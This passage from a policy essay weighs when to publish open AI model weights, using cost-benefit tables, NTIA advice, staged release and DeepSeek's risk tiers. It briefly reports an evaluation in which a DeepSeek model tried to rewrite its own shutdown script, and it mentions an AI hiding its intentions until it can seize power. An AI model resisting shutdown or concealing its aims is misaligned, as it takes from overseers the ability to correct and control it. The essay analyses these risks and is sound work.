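| Case | p | r | H − V | b | Gain from waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0.05 | 0 | 4,500 | 10 | 112.5 | 60 | Wait |
| Likely rival | 0.05 | 0.6 | 4,500 | 10 | 45 | 60 | Publish |
| Likely rival, hosted access during the wait | 0.05 | 0.6 | 4,500 | 4 | 45 | 24 | Wait |
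| Likely rival, rare catastrophe | 0.001 | 0.6 | 450,000 | 10 | 90 | 60 | Wait |

The first two cases differ only in the rival, and the better choice changes once r passes about 0.47. News about someone else's model could therefore give a developer good reason to change its decision, even if it has learned nothing new about its own.

A longer wait should also reveal more. If each month has an 11 percent chance of exposing a danger that nobody has yet found, six months give

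q = 1 − 0.89⁶ = 0.5

as in the table. With no rival, the first month of waiting is worth 0.05 × 0.11 × 4,500 = 24.75, and each further month is worth 11 percent less than the one before. The ninth is worth about 9.7 and costs 10, so the developer should stop after eight. With r at 0.6, even the first month is worth only 9.9.

The calculation leaves out several effects. Defenders can use the delay to repair their software, which reduces the harm even if testing reveals nothing. Tests can raise false alarms, and the developer then gives up V for no reason. Rivals may respond by waiting too or by hurrying to publish first.

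The calculation also adds up gains and losses for everyone, although the developer loses sales during a delay and other people suffer most of the harm. A developer that counts only its own losses will tend to publish too early. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) therefore analyzes liability and the timing of release together. In Gans's model, a longer preparation period, during which attackers have no access, calls for liability at least as high as a shorter one does. But if delaying wider access causes large losses, a shorter period with partial liability may be better.

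### NTIA's advice to monitor

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, advised the Biden administration to monitor open weights without restricting them. In its *Recommendations*, NTIA said there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act if the risks of open models clearly outweighed the benefits. The government could, for example, require a license before release.

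In terms of the calculation, NTIA thought nobody knew p. It also argued that a ban would make p harder to learn, because researchers need published models to study. That is a fair objection to assuming that waiting is the best way to learn p, but by the time researchers discover a danger in published weights, other people already have copies.

NTIA partly addressed this difficulty by proposing to monitor closed models. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it. During that time, officials can study the ability while a developer can still withdraw it. This raises q without making any open developer wait. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the runway for hacking at only four to seven months, whereas Congress took five years to give radio regulators the powers that Hoover's conference had requested in 1922.

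NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* observed in 2024 that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. If the US had restricted its open models then, foreign models would have been weaker substitutes than they are now, when Chinese developers publish most of the leading open models. But there was also less evidence of harm in 2024 to justify a restriction, as Collingridge would have expected.

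### Marginal risk

If people can already download an equally capable model, r is 1 and waiting has no benefit. Many arguments for open release depend on this point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the corresponding test, which is based only on a release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds.

The AI company Thinking Machines applied this test before publishing its Inkling and Inkling-Small models. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it ran its own tests, gave four outside organizations early access to Inkling, and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. The fine-tuned versions were no more useful for hacking or for making biological and chemical weapons than other open models. The company also considered whether the models' ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customizing them, would make dangerous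 abilities easier to use. It concluded that publishing was unlikely to add material risk. The fine-tuning test mattered most because anyone who downloads the models can fine-tune them in the same way.

The test works less well when developers apply it repeatedly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up even if each one looks acceptable. If every release adds 3 percent to the existing risk, the risk doubles after 24 releases (1.03²⁴ ≈ 2.03), even though each release would pass a test that allows increases of up to 5 percent. One careless release also makes the test easier to pass for every later developer. A regulator could avoid this by measuring risk against its level on a fixed date, but it would then have to block some models that add almost nothing to what people can already download.

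*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is stricter, arguing that it would be irresponsible to publish a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, such as one whose expert knowledge of viruses could help an unskilled attacker. The last row of the table shows why someone might agree even if the danger is unlikely and a rival will probably publish. But nobody can measure a chance of one in a thousand from experience. If the true chance is one in ten thousand, the gain from waiting falls to 9 and publishing becomes the better choice.

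### Releasing in stages

A developer can also widen access gradually. Thinking Machines proposes starting with a hosted service for a limited group, then opening it to the public with monitoring, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Before releasing the weights, the developer can let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's machines, so that it can still watch for misuse and end users' access.

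Hosted access gives users part of the benefit during the wait, so it reduces b. In the third row of the table, reducing b from 10 to 4 makes waiting worthwhile even when a rival is likely. The reduction is smaller for users who want open weights to avoid depending on one provider, a benefit that the industry letter on Microsoft's website emphasizes. Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service, so it profits from one of the stages it recommends. It says it has not yet worked out what evidence would justify moving a model from one stage to the next.

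In 2025, Özcan and colleagues proposed access tiers in which only vetted researchers could download the riskier models, as with some medical databases. The original LLaMA leaked under a similar arrangement. Özcan and colleagues also suggested letting researchers work with a model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights, which would be much safer.

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that sorts its models into three tiers. According to *DeepSeek Rewrites the Rules* (Cheng, 2026), a Chinese news report, the company compares each model with the strongest open models and the leading closed ones. The company makes separate comparisons for hacking, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, because a model that is mediocre overall may still be unusually dangerous in one area.

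| Tier | Ability in an area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Measures to reduce the risk, tests without external safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a phased release |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below a "red line," a level of danger the company won't accept |

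L2 models also need an analysis of how close they come to a red line. DeepSeek says it will record both the marginal risk of each release and its contribution to cumulative risk, so it at least acknowledges that small increases can add up.

The tests without safeguards matter because a hosted model's filters aren't included with its weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, reports an outside evaluation by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the filters and 12 percent of the time with them. Testing only the hosted version would have greatly understated how often the downloaded version makes the attempt.

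Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would probably have been an L2 model for hacking under DeepSeek's policy, since it led other open models but was slightly behind the closed GPT-5.5. DeepSeek could therefore have published a similar model with its committee's approval. Because the tiers depend on how a model compares with its competitors, an ability that once put a model in L3 could put it in L2 after closed models improve, although it may be just as dangerous as before. The red lines are supposed to prevent this, but *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* notes that the company relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses. The committee consists of DeepSeek's own staff, so outsiders will have trouble telling how strictly it applies the policy.

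### Waiting for a first disaster

Scott Alexander would wait before seeking any ban. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the public hates paying to prevent a disaster and then overreacts once one has begun. He therefore thinks campaigning for early action is worth the political capital only if the first small disaster, which he calls a foreshock, would come too late to serve as a warning.

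Alexander thinks hacking with open models doesn't meet that condition. He expects that criminals would do billions of dollars of damage and governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. He similarly argues that AI will make biological attackers twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, and that an anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one would be enough to bring a ban. He makes an exception for a superintelligent AI seizing power, since it would hide its intentions until it was ready.

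He raises the best objection himself. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the twofold stage and the thousandfold stage. Going from one to the other takes about nine doublings. If AI doubled attackers' effectiveness every four months, that would take three years. If attempts came at random, once every two years on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be

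e^(−3/2) = 0.22

With a doubling every two months, the chance would be 0.47. These rates are guesses, but they show that the warning could easily fail to come. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

The history of radio gives some support to Alexander's view of politics, since Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 four months after the Titanic sank. That law could silence transmitters already in use, but a ban on publishing weights would leave the attacker's model in circulation, along with any better ones that developers had published since. Alexander's plan therefore depends on the first disaster involving a model far weaker than the most dangerous one anybody has published.

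### Rules that can be revised

Any rule on open release written now will rest on weak evidence, so lawmakers should care how easily someone can change it.

| Design | Example | Who can revise it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits written into the law | Radio Act of 1912 | The legislature | Change may take years |
| Powers that expire | Federal Radio Commission | The legislature, by a set date | Renewal attracts other demands |
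| Compute threshold | EU AI Act | The European Commission | Better training methods make it outdated |
| Trigger based on tested abilities | NTIA's advice | The agency that sets the tests | Tests can miss what a model could do |

The 1912 Act itself set the amateurs' wavelength and power limits, and the secretary of commerce could not add rules of his own. In 1927 Congress instead gave the Federal Radio Commission its main licensing powers for only one year, after which they were to pass to the secretary. Congress therefore had to reconsider the arrangement in March 1928. It extended the commission's powers for another year, but the same law imposed the equal division of stations among the five zones. Congress extended the powers indefinitely in December 1929. An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider a rule, but they may change it for reasons unrelated to how well it worked.

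Computation thresholds are easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computation it used. NTIA accepted them as a first filter but warned that any such number goes out of date. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had covered models with "tens of billions of parameters," meaning weights. Within months, Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, outperformed the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several tests. Some AI tools for designing biological molecules have only hundreds of millions of weights. Computation thresholds also become outdated. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in two years, well below the EU's threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can also designate a model that used less computation as a systemic risk if its abilities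 justify it.

A trigger based on tested abilities is closer to what regulators care about. NTIA proposed that for each risk the government choose warning signs, set a threshold for each and prepare responses in advance. But a test shows only what testers got a model to do, and further training can add abilities, as it did with GLM-5.2. Thresholds can also stay in place after the evidence for them no longer holds. Genus and Stirling recall that in the 1930s the findings of one leading scientist, Kehoe, determined an official limit on lead exposure that turned out to be wrong.

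President Trump's June 2026 order uses a classified test of models' hacking ability for its voluntary reviews. Keeping the test secret stops developers from training on it, but also stops outsiders from checking whether the test's threshold makes sense. If review became compulsory, a developer might ask a court what standard officials were applying, the question Judge Wilkerson asked about Hoover's assignment of broadcasting hours.

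In August the administration told companies that open-weight models would stay outside the reviews. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues that safety reviews have no force unless governments ban the models that fail, including open ones. It compares such a ban to gun control, which improves public safety even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison is reasonable for casual users, but one person with a banned model can make copies for everyone, whereas a smuggler has to supply each gun separately.

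The Federal Radio Commission could tighten a rule and move stations that were already on the air. A regulator of weights can loosen a rule at any time, but a stricter rule affects only models that developers have not yet published. A trigger therefore has to take effect early, which is a reason to base it on closed models. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview more than four months before Z.ai published weights that came close to matching its hacking ability. Officials who waited for an open model to show the same ability would have had about two weeks to act before the release, and only because Z.ai chose to delay it.
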